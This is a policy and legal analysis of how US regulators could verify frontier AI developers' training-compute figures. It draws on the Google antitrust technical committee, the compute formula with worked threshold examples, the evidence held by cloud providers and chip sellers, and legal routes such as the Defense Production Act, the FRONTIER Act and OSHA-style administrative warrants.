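In August the parties were still working out the staff's working conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposed protecting staff from having to testify about their work. It also proposed a list of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, that former members and staff could not normally join for a year. This would reduce conflicts of interest but also rule out many of the most likely employers for people who understand large AI systems. It was still undecided who would cover the staff's legal risks.

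It is too early to judge the committee, which has not yet had the chance to show whether it can catch Google breaking the rules. Mehta expected the setup to take about a year, and in the spring the government thought competitors would start receiving data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

An appeal could also change its task. Both sides have appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Mehta refused in May to pause the remedies, partly because the data sharing was still months away. The government must give 45 days' notice before the first competitor gets access, so that Google can ask for a pause again. In the fall, Google complained that the government's proposed measures went beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching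 With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Late, announced and temporary

This kind of access can take years to obtain. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and had no right to inspect the company's premises or systems under a judgment until more than five years later. A settlement can be much quicker, but the government still has to investigate first and build a case strong enough to make the company agree.

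Officials and monitors also normally announce what they want to see, so a company could hide a document before the visit, just as it could after receiving a subpoena. A permanent technical staff makes this harder, because engineers who monitor a system for months can notice when the records don't match its behavior, and the company would have to keep up the deception the whole time. In that respect, the Microsoft committee may have been more useful than a single surprise inspection, which might have produced a copy of the faulty documentation without revealing what was wrong with it.

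Even a good monitor needs some cooperation from the company. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments it had made in a dispute over copyright and news. One violation was its failure to cooperate with the trustee who monitored them. A monitor can usually tell when a company stops answering questions, even though it may not be able to tell what the company is hiding, and the French authority could penalize the lack of cooperation directly.

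On-site access also cannot fix a badly written obligation. After the European Commission's Android decision, Google showed users a list of search engines to choose from but made rivals bid for places on it. According to Arnao and colleagues, the auction favored companies that earned the most from each user, and Google changed the design only after two years. Seeing the problem did not require inspecting Google's offices, because the list was on people's phones.

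A judgment also binds only the company in the case. The Justice Department can use the search judgment to inspect Google's records, but not those of OpenAI or Anthropic, although both offer competing products. It would need to win or settle a separate case against each, and the inspections would have to relate to that case's subject. The search judgment covers Google's generative AI products because they compete with search, but it does not require Google to report training compute, so the government could not use it just to audit how Google trained a model.

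The right to inspect also expires eventually. If the government discovers within four years after the Google judgment ends that the company had violated it, the government can ask the court to order at least four more years of compliance. Otherwise the inspections stop, even if officials still don't trust the company. To get access earlier and keep it longer, the government would have to put a similar clause in something the company needs, such as a license or a public contract, before any dispute begins.

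## What a compute verifier must see and which US laws reach it

A developer calculates its training compute by multiplying a few numbers. An investigator with the records behind those numbers could catch a large error in the total, but would find it harder to prove a small error near a legal threshold.

Congress has not passed a law for checking compute figures. The Defense Production Act and the export control statute authorize inspections, but for other purposes. California and New York impose duties on developers of models above a compute threshold but don't require them to report the compute figure. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would rely mainly on private auditors.

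### The arithmetic of a compute claim

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilization

The peak is the fastest rate at which one chip can calculate. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve during training. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data, exchange results with each other and sometimes break down.

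Take a developer that runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and the utilization is 40%, the total is about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the 10^26 threshold in the California law and the FRONTIER Act, but above the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With 35,000 chips, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold. Other changes can have the same effect:

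| Chips | Days | Utilization | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 90 | 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 20,000 | 145 | 40% | 1.002 × 10^26 | Barely |
| 20,000 | 90 | 65% | 1.01 × 10^26 | Barely |
| 35,000 | 90 | 40% | 1.09 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 35,000 | 90 | 36% | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |

The last two rows differ by only four percentage points of utilization, and a bookkeeping choice could produce the same difference in the total a developer reports. If the 35,000 chips stood idle for nine of the 90 days, a 40% average over all 90 days already includes the idle time. A developer that multiplied 40% by 81 days would subtract it twice and report 9.8 × 10^25.

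The peak and the utilization also have to refer to the same number format, because many chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

A verifier can compare the result with an estimate based on the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the first example. The two figures can differ because developers often repeat some calculations to save memory, which adds to the chips' work but not to the design estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, analyzes how to account for these repeated operations, among other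 problems.

Which runs are added together may matter more than any of this. If the developer in the first example then spent another 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^26. Both the California law and the FRONTIER Act count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Neither mentions abandoned runs or the computing an older model used to write training text for the new one. A verifier therefore needs a model's history as well as a count of the hardware.

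### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs, which list the jobs on each chip | Chip count and run time | Developer or cloud company | The holder can edit or delete them |
| Cloud invoices and usage data | Chip-hours rented | Cloud company and developer | They miss chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere |
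| Chip purchase and delivery records | The most chips a developer could have used | Chip seller, server maker and buyer | They do not show where the chips are now or what they do |
| Power data | Rough size and timing of a run | Utility and data center operator | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Utilization, and which runs belong together | Developer | The developer can leave some out |
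| Performance counters on the chips | Operations performed | Whoever controls the chips | That person may be able to alter the readings |

A developer could easily falsify one log but would have trouble making all these records agree. A verifier can use this by accounting for every chip-hour, including those spent on other work. At the speed and utilization in the first example, a run needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26. A developer with 35,000 chips has about 76 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A declared run that uses 20,000 of them throughout accounts for 43 million, which leaves 32 million to explain. Unless the developer can show what the other chips were doing, the verifier cannot rule out that it used them to push the declared run over the threshold.

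Outside companies can confirm parts of this. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it billed, and a chip seller knows how many chips it shipped, but usually neither can tell which runs contributed to a model. Some cloud providers also have a stake in the answer because they are entitled to a share of the developer's revenue. Google trains models in its own data centers on chips it designed, so a verifier would have no independent cloud provider to ask.

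Delivery records can also go out of date as chips move. At hearings in early December 2026, US senators questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

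Power data are harder to hide from outsiders. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts and 35,000 need 49. The utility would notice that difference, but it could not tell 36% utilization from 40%, or AI training from a large climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power data would misidentify other work as AI training.

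An inspector in the data center can count the chips, read their serial numbers and see how they are connected. A visit may be the only way to discover that a building holds more chips than the company declared. But an inspector who arrives after the run has ended cannot see what the chips did during it, so the visit is then mostly another way to collect logs. To measure the run independently, the verifier would need a trustworthy device in place while it was happening.

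### What verification researchers consider feasible

Most research on compute verification is about treaties, in which one government must check on another that may be determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking the computing uses a party has declared and making sure there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. They think the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well these would work against a small group of loyal insiders. Cheaters could probably get around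 the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that most of the methods it examines need years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. It argues that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

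A verifier could check a declared run by repeating part of it. It would start from one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. But the developer would have to hand over its most valuable secrets, so both sides would need a computing facility they trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group and only slow links to chips outside it. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This could help a developer show, without the verifier having to read any code, that chips it says are serving customers are not secretly training a model.

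Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records are ready now, as is power monitoring for rough detection. Software that identifies AI training from signs such as power and network use reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work, and it becomes less accurate when a training run is spread over several cloud companies.

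A secure counter inside each chip would come closest to measuring the total directly. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but the company designed them to find faults, and someone with access to the chip's internal software can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a regulator could not rely on one before about 2032, even if work started today. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model is also among the least mature methods.

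Compute verification is probably more feasible under domestic regulation than under a treaty, because American courts can order employees to testify and can enforce subpoenas against many of the cloud companies and chip sellers. Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as it reveals tampering. Even so, current methods are better at detecting that 15,000 chips are missing than at determining whether utilization was 36% or 40%.

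### The 2023 executive order and the Defense Production Act

The federal government has tried compute-based reporting once. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report on their training activities, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

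Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The rule applied to clusters with a peak speed starting at 10^20 operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the example above. A company could therefore train a model above the first threshold on a cluster well below this one.

Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Ansari concludes that the order showed that compute reporting is workable. That seems too strong a conclusion, since the requirement lasted less than 15 months, and Ansari accepts that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to cheat.

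The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry toward the needs of national defense. Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President demand reports, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" as is needed to administer the Act. This power goes further than the FTC's right of access, which covers only documents. On its face, section 705 would let an official inspect a data center as well as its logs.

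The government can use this power only to carry out the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. It must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. Critics of the 2023 order argued that general AI safety reporting stretched a law meant for defense production.

Section 705 also gives little detail on what happens if a company keeps an inspector out. A court can order the company to testify or produce documents, and a willful refusal to comply can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the section does not mention warrants or forced entry. Under *See* and *Barlow's*, the company could probably insist on a warrant.

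The Act's main powers are also temporary, and in 2018 Congress extended them only to September 30, 2025. Without a later extension, a demand made today would have to rely on a clause in Section 705 that keeps the power in force for two years after the Act lapses, which would be until September 2027. A company might argue that the Act's expiry provision ends Section 705 along with most of the title that contains it. A verifier that planned to work for years would need a longer-lasting legal power.

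### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date. Its enforcement section (50 U.S.C. 4820) lets the Commerce Department require and inspect books and records from anyone subject to the law, issue subpoenas, and search or seize goods under export control. The department can also check after delivery that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

These powers are suited to checking the first number in the formula. Commerce can ask a chip seller where it sent its products and ask a foreign data center to show them. It can also attach conditions to an export license, so it could require a foreign buyer to report how it uses the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that such checks could replace some export bans on whole countries.

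But Commerce has these powers to enforce export rules. A developer does not export anything just by training a model in Virginia on chips that have never left the country. Commerce could demand the developer's training logs if it suspected, for example, that the developer had moved chips abroad illegally. It could not demand them merely because it doubted the developer's compute figure.

### California and New York

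California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

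Neither law requires developers to report how much compute they used or sets up routine inspections of data centers. A developer decides for itself whether a model is above the threshold. If it decides wrongly, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation in California, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Both attorneys general also have general subpoena powers, so they could demand training logs from a developer if they had some reason to suspect it of hiding a covered model.

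That reason might come from an employee. California's law protects certain staff who report violations or serious dangers. This fits Baker and colleagues' view that whistleblower programs are among the methods closest to being ready.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill. It also describes the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released around the same time. The draft was the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act.

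### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four other members of both parties on July 23, 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) exempts any company that has never started training a model above 10^26 operations, however much it spends. Large investments in AI research and development matter for the bill's heavier duties, though a supporter in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praised the bill for tying coverage to them.

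| Category | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; tell Commerce about serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with Commerce; hire an outside auditor every year |
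| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. This official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if gains in efficiency made smaller training runs dangerous. The official would still have to consider such gains when setting the threshold.

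#### What the auditors could see

The yearly auditor would check whether the company was following its own safety framework. The company would have to give the auditor "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information the auditor reasonably needed. The company could require the auditor to read documents on company premises and could restrict copying and note-taking.

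The licensed verification organizations would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. They would have to show Commerce that they were independent of the AI industry and describe in their reports any significant limits on their access. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an earlier finding, and could ask for the full report and the material behind it. It could therefore see some of a developer's internal records without sending its own inspectors.

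These organizations could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned of the problem. But people could sue them over a catastrophe only for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. They would also work for the companies they assessed, and PwC's favorable reports on Facebook show how little an outside assessor may notice.

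None of these reviews has to cover the compute total, though an auditor might examine training logs to understand a model's risks. The bill also does not require developers to state the total when they register or in the reports they publish with new models. It penalizes knowingly false statements in those reports, but only on subjects the reports must cover.

This leaves a gap at the threshold, because a company that wrongly claimed all its models had stayed below 10^26 would not have to hire the auditor who might discover the error. Under *Oklahoma Press*, an agency with subpoena power could investigate whether the law covered the company, but the July bill gives Commerce no such power and no right to enter a company's premises. The Attorney General could sue the company and obtain its records through the lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to sue.

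#### Penalties and emergency orders

Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. The Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports, could ask a court to impose the penalties and order compliance.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or restrict how the company used it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could face up to ten years in prison.

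A company would take such an order seriously, but Commerce could hardly use the power to make a developer open its logs, because a doubtful compute figure is not an imminent catastrophe.

#### A revised bill and its rivals

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the July bill's preemption clause. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for AI developers. Because the bill gave Commerce no subpoena power, it might have weakened the state attorneys general without giving a federal regulator the same ability to investigate.

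The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing AI models. On September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action after the referral. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month, while AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

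By early December, Trahan had a revised version that no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the proposal as the least prescriptive of three serious ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

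The SAFE AI Act may create the greatest need for compute verification. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and obey limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, and a limit on it would have little effect if nobody could check how much companies used. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

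The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could start checking compute records long before Congress acts, but only if their assignments include the training logs.

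## Which antitrust routes a compute verification regime could borrow

The waiting period in merger review is the antitrust tool most worth borrowing, because a company that responds slowly delays its own merger. The next most useful tool is demanding records from cloud providers, since a developer cannot delete another company's records. But neither tool would let officials search a developer's own premises for hidden chips or logs. Congress would have to create that power, and administrative warrants are the most promising basis for it.

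The table compares the antitrust routes and adds the inspection power that US antitrust agencies lack. The decisive records show how many chip-hours went into a particular model.

| Route | Reaches the decisive records? | Acts before the run or release? | Works if the developer is dishonest? | Protects secrets and model weights? | New law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, waiting period and second request | Yes, if the request covers training logs | Yes, before release | Partly: stalling hurts the developer, but it still searches its own files | Yes, with merger-style confidentiality | A duty to file and a ban on early release |
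| CIDs to developers, cloud providers and chip sellers | Mostly | Only if something else delays the release | Partly: outside records can expose a false answer | Yes for usage data, less so for full logs | Authority to investigate compute figures |
| Periodic special reports | No, mainly totals | Yes, if frequent enough | No, unless another report contradicts them | Yes | A regular duty to report, with larger penalties |
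| Criminal search warrant | Yes | Rarely | Yes, once there is probable cause | Partly: agents may copy whole drives | A clearly defined compute statement |
| Leniency and whistleblower rewards | Indirectly | Sometimes | Yes, if an insider talks | Partly | Rules on amnesty and rewards |
| Access clause in a license, contract or settlement | Yes, within its terms | Yes, if agreed early | Partly, because visits are announced | Yes, by negotiation | A statute for licenses, usually none for contracts |
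| Data center inspection under an administrative warrant | Yes, for chips and records on site | Yes | Yes, more than any other civil route | Yes, if the warrant excludes weights | An inspection statute |

Lawmakers and researchers have already proposed compute reports, record-keeping by cloud companies, government access before release and data center inspections. The second request for compute records, the amnesty for corrected figures and the inspection plan described below are extrapolated from antitrust and workplace safety practice.

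Most of the routes need Congress to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Holding back a release

A waiting period could apply before training or before release. If it applied before training, the agency would have only a plan to check, and the delay could be expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 35,000 idle chips would cost about $1.7 million a day, or $50 million over 30 days, though the developer could use them for other work. If it applied before release, the agency could check the total compute actually used, and the chips would be free for the next project. The developer would still lose sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, and its customers would get the model later.

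A release hold leaves one serious gap because a developer can still use a finished model internally for months. Some of the incidents behind the FTC's current investigation involved unreleased models. Requiring developers to file a brief notice before a training run, without having to wait for approval, would partly close this gap. The agency could use the notice to require the developer and its cloud provider to keep their logs from the first day.

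The duty to file should also start well below the threshold for heavier duties. A developer that wrongly counted its compute as 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to file under a 10^25 threshold, but not under the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold. Merger law similarly requires companies to report many deals that turn out to be harmless.

The closest bill is Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Refusing could cost a developer at least $100,000 a day. But the bill defines frontier models by what they can do, not by compute, and a developer could release its model even if the agency had not finished testing. A second request, by contrast, would extend the waiting period until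 the developer had answered.

Other proposals would let governments stop dangerous models. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky ones (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Both powers seem too drastic for a missing training log. A waiting period suits that problem better, because the developer can end it by producing the log.

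The agency should also face a deadline, or it could delay a model's release indefinitely by requesting more information. Merger law gives the antitrust agencies 30 days after both parties comply with their requests. Ten days might be enough for the narrower question of how much compute a model used. After that, the agency would have to go to court or let the release proceed.

### Demands to cloud providers and chip sellers

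Because a developer searches its own files, the agency should also send CIDs to its cloud providers and chip sellers. These companies usually have less reason to hide anything, and their records limit how many chips the developer can plausibly claim to have used.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes requiring cloud providers to check their customers' compute reports. Providers could probably tell training from other uses with data they already collect. Ansari describes a related proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. Both proposals are weak because a customer can split a run among several providers. An agency that received reports from all of them could add the pieces together, but it would still miss computing done on the developer's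 own chips.

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that the government can probably require providers to report objective figures such as processing power and training time. Lu also argues that forcing providers to open encrypted customer data would probably violate the Fourth Amendment, and that forcing them to build decryption tools would probably violate the First.

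Lu's distinction also matters in practice because Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud customers can keep their own encryption keys. The provider may therefore hold training logs it cannot read, but it can still report how many chips it supplied and for how long.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that probably covers rented computing, adds another limit. With an administrative subpoena, an agency can get a customer's name, payment details and periods of use. It generally needs a court order for more detailed usage records, and usually a criminal warrant for stored content. But the Act also lets an agency make a provider preserve records for 90 days while it seeks an order, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell its customer. A verifier could therefore have the provider's copies preserved before the developer knew about the inquiry.

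### Regular reports

Regular reports cost little, and they would give the agency earlier figures to compare with a company's answers to a civil investigative demand (CID). The FTC could require these reports through special report orders, but the daily penalty for ignoring an order is too small to be a deterrent.

Warner's proposed Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act shows what stronger penalties might look like. According to King & Spalding, it would cover data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, enough for about 18,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Penalties would be up to $50,000 a day for a negligent failure to report, and up to $100,000 for a knowing failure or a materially misleading report. The bill would also void confidentiality clauses that block the required disclosures.

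But those reports would cover electricity, water and land use, and existing data centers would file them only once a year. A yearly electricity total could show that a building was much busier than its owner claimed, but not when a 90-day training run took place or which model it produced. A compute statute would have to require reports of chip counts and chip-hours, preferably every quarter and from both the developer and the cloud provider.

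### When a false compute figure is a crime

A criminal search warrant requires a suspected crime. Training a large model is not a crime, but lying about it to a federal agency can be. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law applies even if the statement was voluntary and not made under oath.

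A company could therefore break this law by volunteering a false figure. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to new models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A developer that knowingly understated its compute in talks about this testing might commit a crime if the figure mattered to the testing. A false figure in a blog post would probably not break the law if no agency had a related decision to make.

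Prosecutors would find falsity and intent the hardest to prove. If the form did not define utilization, a developer that subtracted idle time twice and so stayed just under 10^26 FLOP could argue that its answer was true on a reasonable reading. Leaving out 15,000 chips would be much harder to explain, but prosecutors would still have to show that a particular person, or the company through its staff, knew about them.

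A developer might also mislead with a true statement, such as "pretraining used 20,000 chips", without mentioning that a later phase used 35,000. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar law on loan applications does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 separately covers concealing a fact by a trick or scheme, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the D.C. Circuit held that this requires a legal duty to disclose the fact. A compute form would therefore have to require figures for every phase of training and specify what to count.

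The bills in Congress do not do this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would prohibit knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The prohibition does not mention training compute, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would make some AI development itself a crime. Anyone who tried to violate or get around the bill's pauses and prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Under such a law, agents could search for evidence of forbidden training without first finding a false statement. They would still need probable cause, so they would get the warrant late unless an insider had talked.

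### Leniency and rewards for insiders

Unlike a cartel member, a developer that miscounts its compute may have no partner who could confess first. If a cloud provider knowingly issued false usage records for the developer, the first of the two to confess might deserve leniency, but such cases would probably be rare.

A more useful version would let a developer avoid penalties if it reported an error before the agency asked and handed over the records behind both the original and corrected figures. The developer should not get this protection after receiving a civil investigative demand (CID). Otherwise, companies could wait for an investigator to notice an error before correcting it.

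Employees are the better target, since many engineers must know roughly how large a training run was. The June draft would prohibit retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal law in AI development, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Protection from being fired may not be enough to persuade someone to report a violation if their shares would lose value when the report became public.

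How much a reward would help depends on the size of the penalty. If a false figure counted as one violation with a $1 million maximum, a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, which a senior AI engineer might earn in a few months. If each day without a correction counted separately, 100 days could bring a $100 million penalty and a $30 million reward. A reward that large might tempt people to report honest disagreements about counting, so the agency would need staff who could quickly dismiss weak tips.

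### Access in return for something the developer wants

A federal agency that buys an AI model could require access to training records in the contract. The developer would agree to keep its logs, let officials read them on a few days' notice and answer questions from a technical monitor. The agency could often do this without a new statute, but a developer could avoid these terms by not selling to the government. A court might also question a condition that had little to do with the purchase.

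A license would reach every developer or data center that needed one. Congress would have to create it, but the constitutional case for it is fairly good, because the Supreme Court said in *See* that it was not questioning programs that require an inspection before a business opens. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, would use permits in a similar way, since the Energy Department could make future permits conditional on compliance with the bill's construction ban and reporting rules.

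Settlements come too late to be a main route, but a developer that has already given one false figure is a good candidate for years of monitoring under one.

### Data center inspections under administrative warrants

Sanders's moratorium bill would also let the Energy Department verify information with subpoenas, written questions and inspections. But it sets out no warrant procedure, and the reports it requires cover water, energy, emissions and jobs, not chips. If a company refused entry, the department would need a warrant under *Barlow's*. A bill meant for compute verification should say how inspectors get a warrant and what they can examine.

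Workplace safety is the obvious model, since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has worked under *Barlow's* since 1978. One of its inspection programs selects workplaces partly by the injury rates employers report. It also includes some employers that reported low rates, to check their accuracy, and some that failed to report. A compute verifier would want to select inspection targets in much the same way.

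Inspectors normally arrive unannounced, and tipping off an employer without permission is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail. The inspectors show their credentials and explain the purpose of the visit, then walk through the site with representatives of the employer and the workers. They can take photographs and interview employees privately. If the employer refuses entry, they leave, and the agency applies to a judge for a warrant, normally without telling the employer. The agency can also get a warrant beforehand if the employer has refused entry in the past, or if the visit needs experts or special equipment, both of which a data center inspection would need.

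Judges sometimes rule against OSHA. After an electrical accident at a Mar-Jac poultry plant in Georgia in 2016, OSHA wanted to extend its inspection to several other hazards, relying largely on the company's injury logs. A magistrate judge issued the warrant, but the company challenged it before the wider inspection began. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the logs did not give enough reason to suspect violations. The Sixth Circuit held in *McLaughlin v. Kings Island* (1988) that OSHA needs a warrant or a subpoena even to see injury records that every employer must keep.

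A compute statute could avoid some of these disputes by setting out a neutral plan for inspections. The agency might visit every data center above 25 megawatts once every two years, plus a few more chosen at random. It might also visit whenever a developer's declaration and its cloud provider's records differed by more than 20%.

The warrant would let inspectors count chips, read serial numbers, examine the network connections and copy the usage logs it names. It would exclude model weights, training text, email and other customers' data. It is unclear whether an administrative warrant can cover a company's correspondence, and these limits would avoid that question.

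If reporting a false figure were a crime, a developer could argue that the inspection is really a criminal search. OSHA has operated despite a similar problem, since false statements in required safety records are also crimes. The inspection would probably withstand that challenge as long as the agency's main purpose is to establish the figure rather than to prosecute someone.

### Could data centers be a closely regulated industry?

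If data centers were a closely regulated industry, inspectors might not need a warrant. The argument for treating them as one starts with *Donovan v. Dewey*, which did not require a long history of regulation. Congress could write detailed rules for large training sites, with licenses, records and regular visits, and then cite those rules as the reason owners should expect inspections. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) noted that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a "clear and significant risk" to the public, and Congress could argue that the most powerful models do pose such a risk.

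Some lower courts have applied the exception generously. Maine requires lobster boats to carry electronic trackers that report their location whenever the boats are in the water. In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld the rule as a reasonable search of a closely regulated industry, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative law firm that opposes the rule, quotes the court as saying that the rule's "primary purpose" was to protect a whale species. If a state can track lobster boats continuously for that reason, Congress could argue that it can meter large training clusters to protect people.

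Landmark complains that courts could find nearly any industry closely regulated under the current test, and it wants the Supreme Court to narrow the exception. The lobsterman's lawyers were still asking the Court to hear the case in July 2026 (Pacific Legal Foundation, *Petitioner's Reply Brief*, 2026). A data center statute that relied on the exception could therefore lose its legal basis soon after Congress passed it.

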